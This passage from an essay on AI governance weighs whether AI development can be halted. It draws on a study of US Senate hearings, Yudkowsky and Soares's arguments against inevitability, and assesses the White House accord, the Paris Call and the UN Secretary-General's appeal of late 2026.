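None of these policies can begin if legislators believe that nobody can stop AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found that industry witnesses repeatedly presented AI as inevitable and that senators adopted the idea.

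William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach also noticed that the industry contradicted itself by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that strict rules could hold it back.

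The study relies on one researcher's reading of selected passages and does not measure how often the theme appeared. The speakers also made different claims. Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms, but this doesn't mean nobody can stop the training of larger models. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do, and such a prediction can help make itself true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that technology is inevitable in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the United States already slows or restricts nuclear power, new drugs, house building and hairdressing, often more than they would like. A ban on developing more capable AI could still allow today's chatbots and self-driving cars, so most people would hardly notice it. They also suggest fitting AI chips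 with kill switches, as a cheap precaution that would not be enough by itself.

Their examples show that governments can slow an industry at home. Few show a government stopping something that many people want, and none shows rivals stopping together. AI meets only some of Anders Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Large data centres are easy to see, but demand for AI is strong and no single authority controls the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect demand to collapse once people understand that superintelligence would kill them too. That might happen, but only if people accept a prediction that many experts dispute.

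### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have begun to make commitments on AI safety, but none of this autumn's three main initiatives includes a way to stop development.

President Trump and leading technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

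The auditors could provide some of the early warning that Barnett recommends, if they see the strongest internal models and can report what they find to the government. But the deadlines concern safety inside each company, and do not limit training or bind foreign developers. The government has stronger ways to remove a product than the accord. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but that order did not stop anyone from training new ones.

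Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the technology site The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could help governments recognise when they need to stop. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A halt without the two leading countries would fail, so the Paris Call preserves very little ability to stop.

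The appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres is the broadest of the three. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Such a framework could include the inspections and shared information that a halt would need, and bring in countries that the other initiatives leave out. So far he has only made a request, and while governments consider it, better training methods will make a halt harder to enforce.
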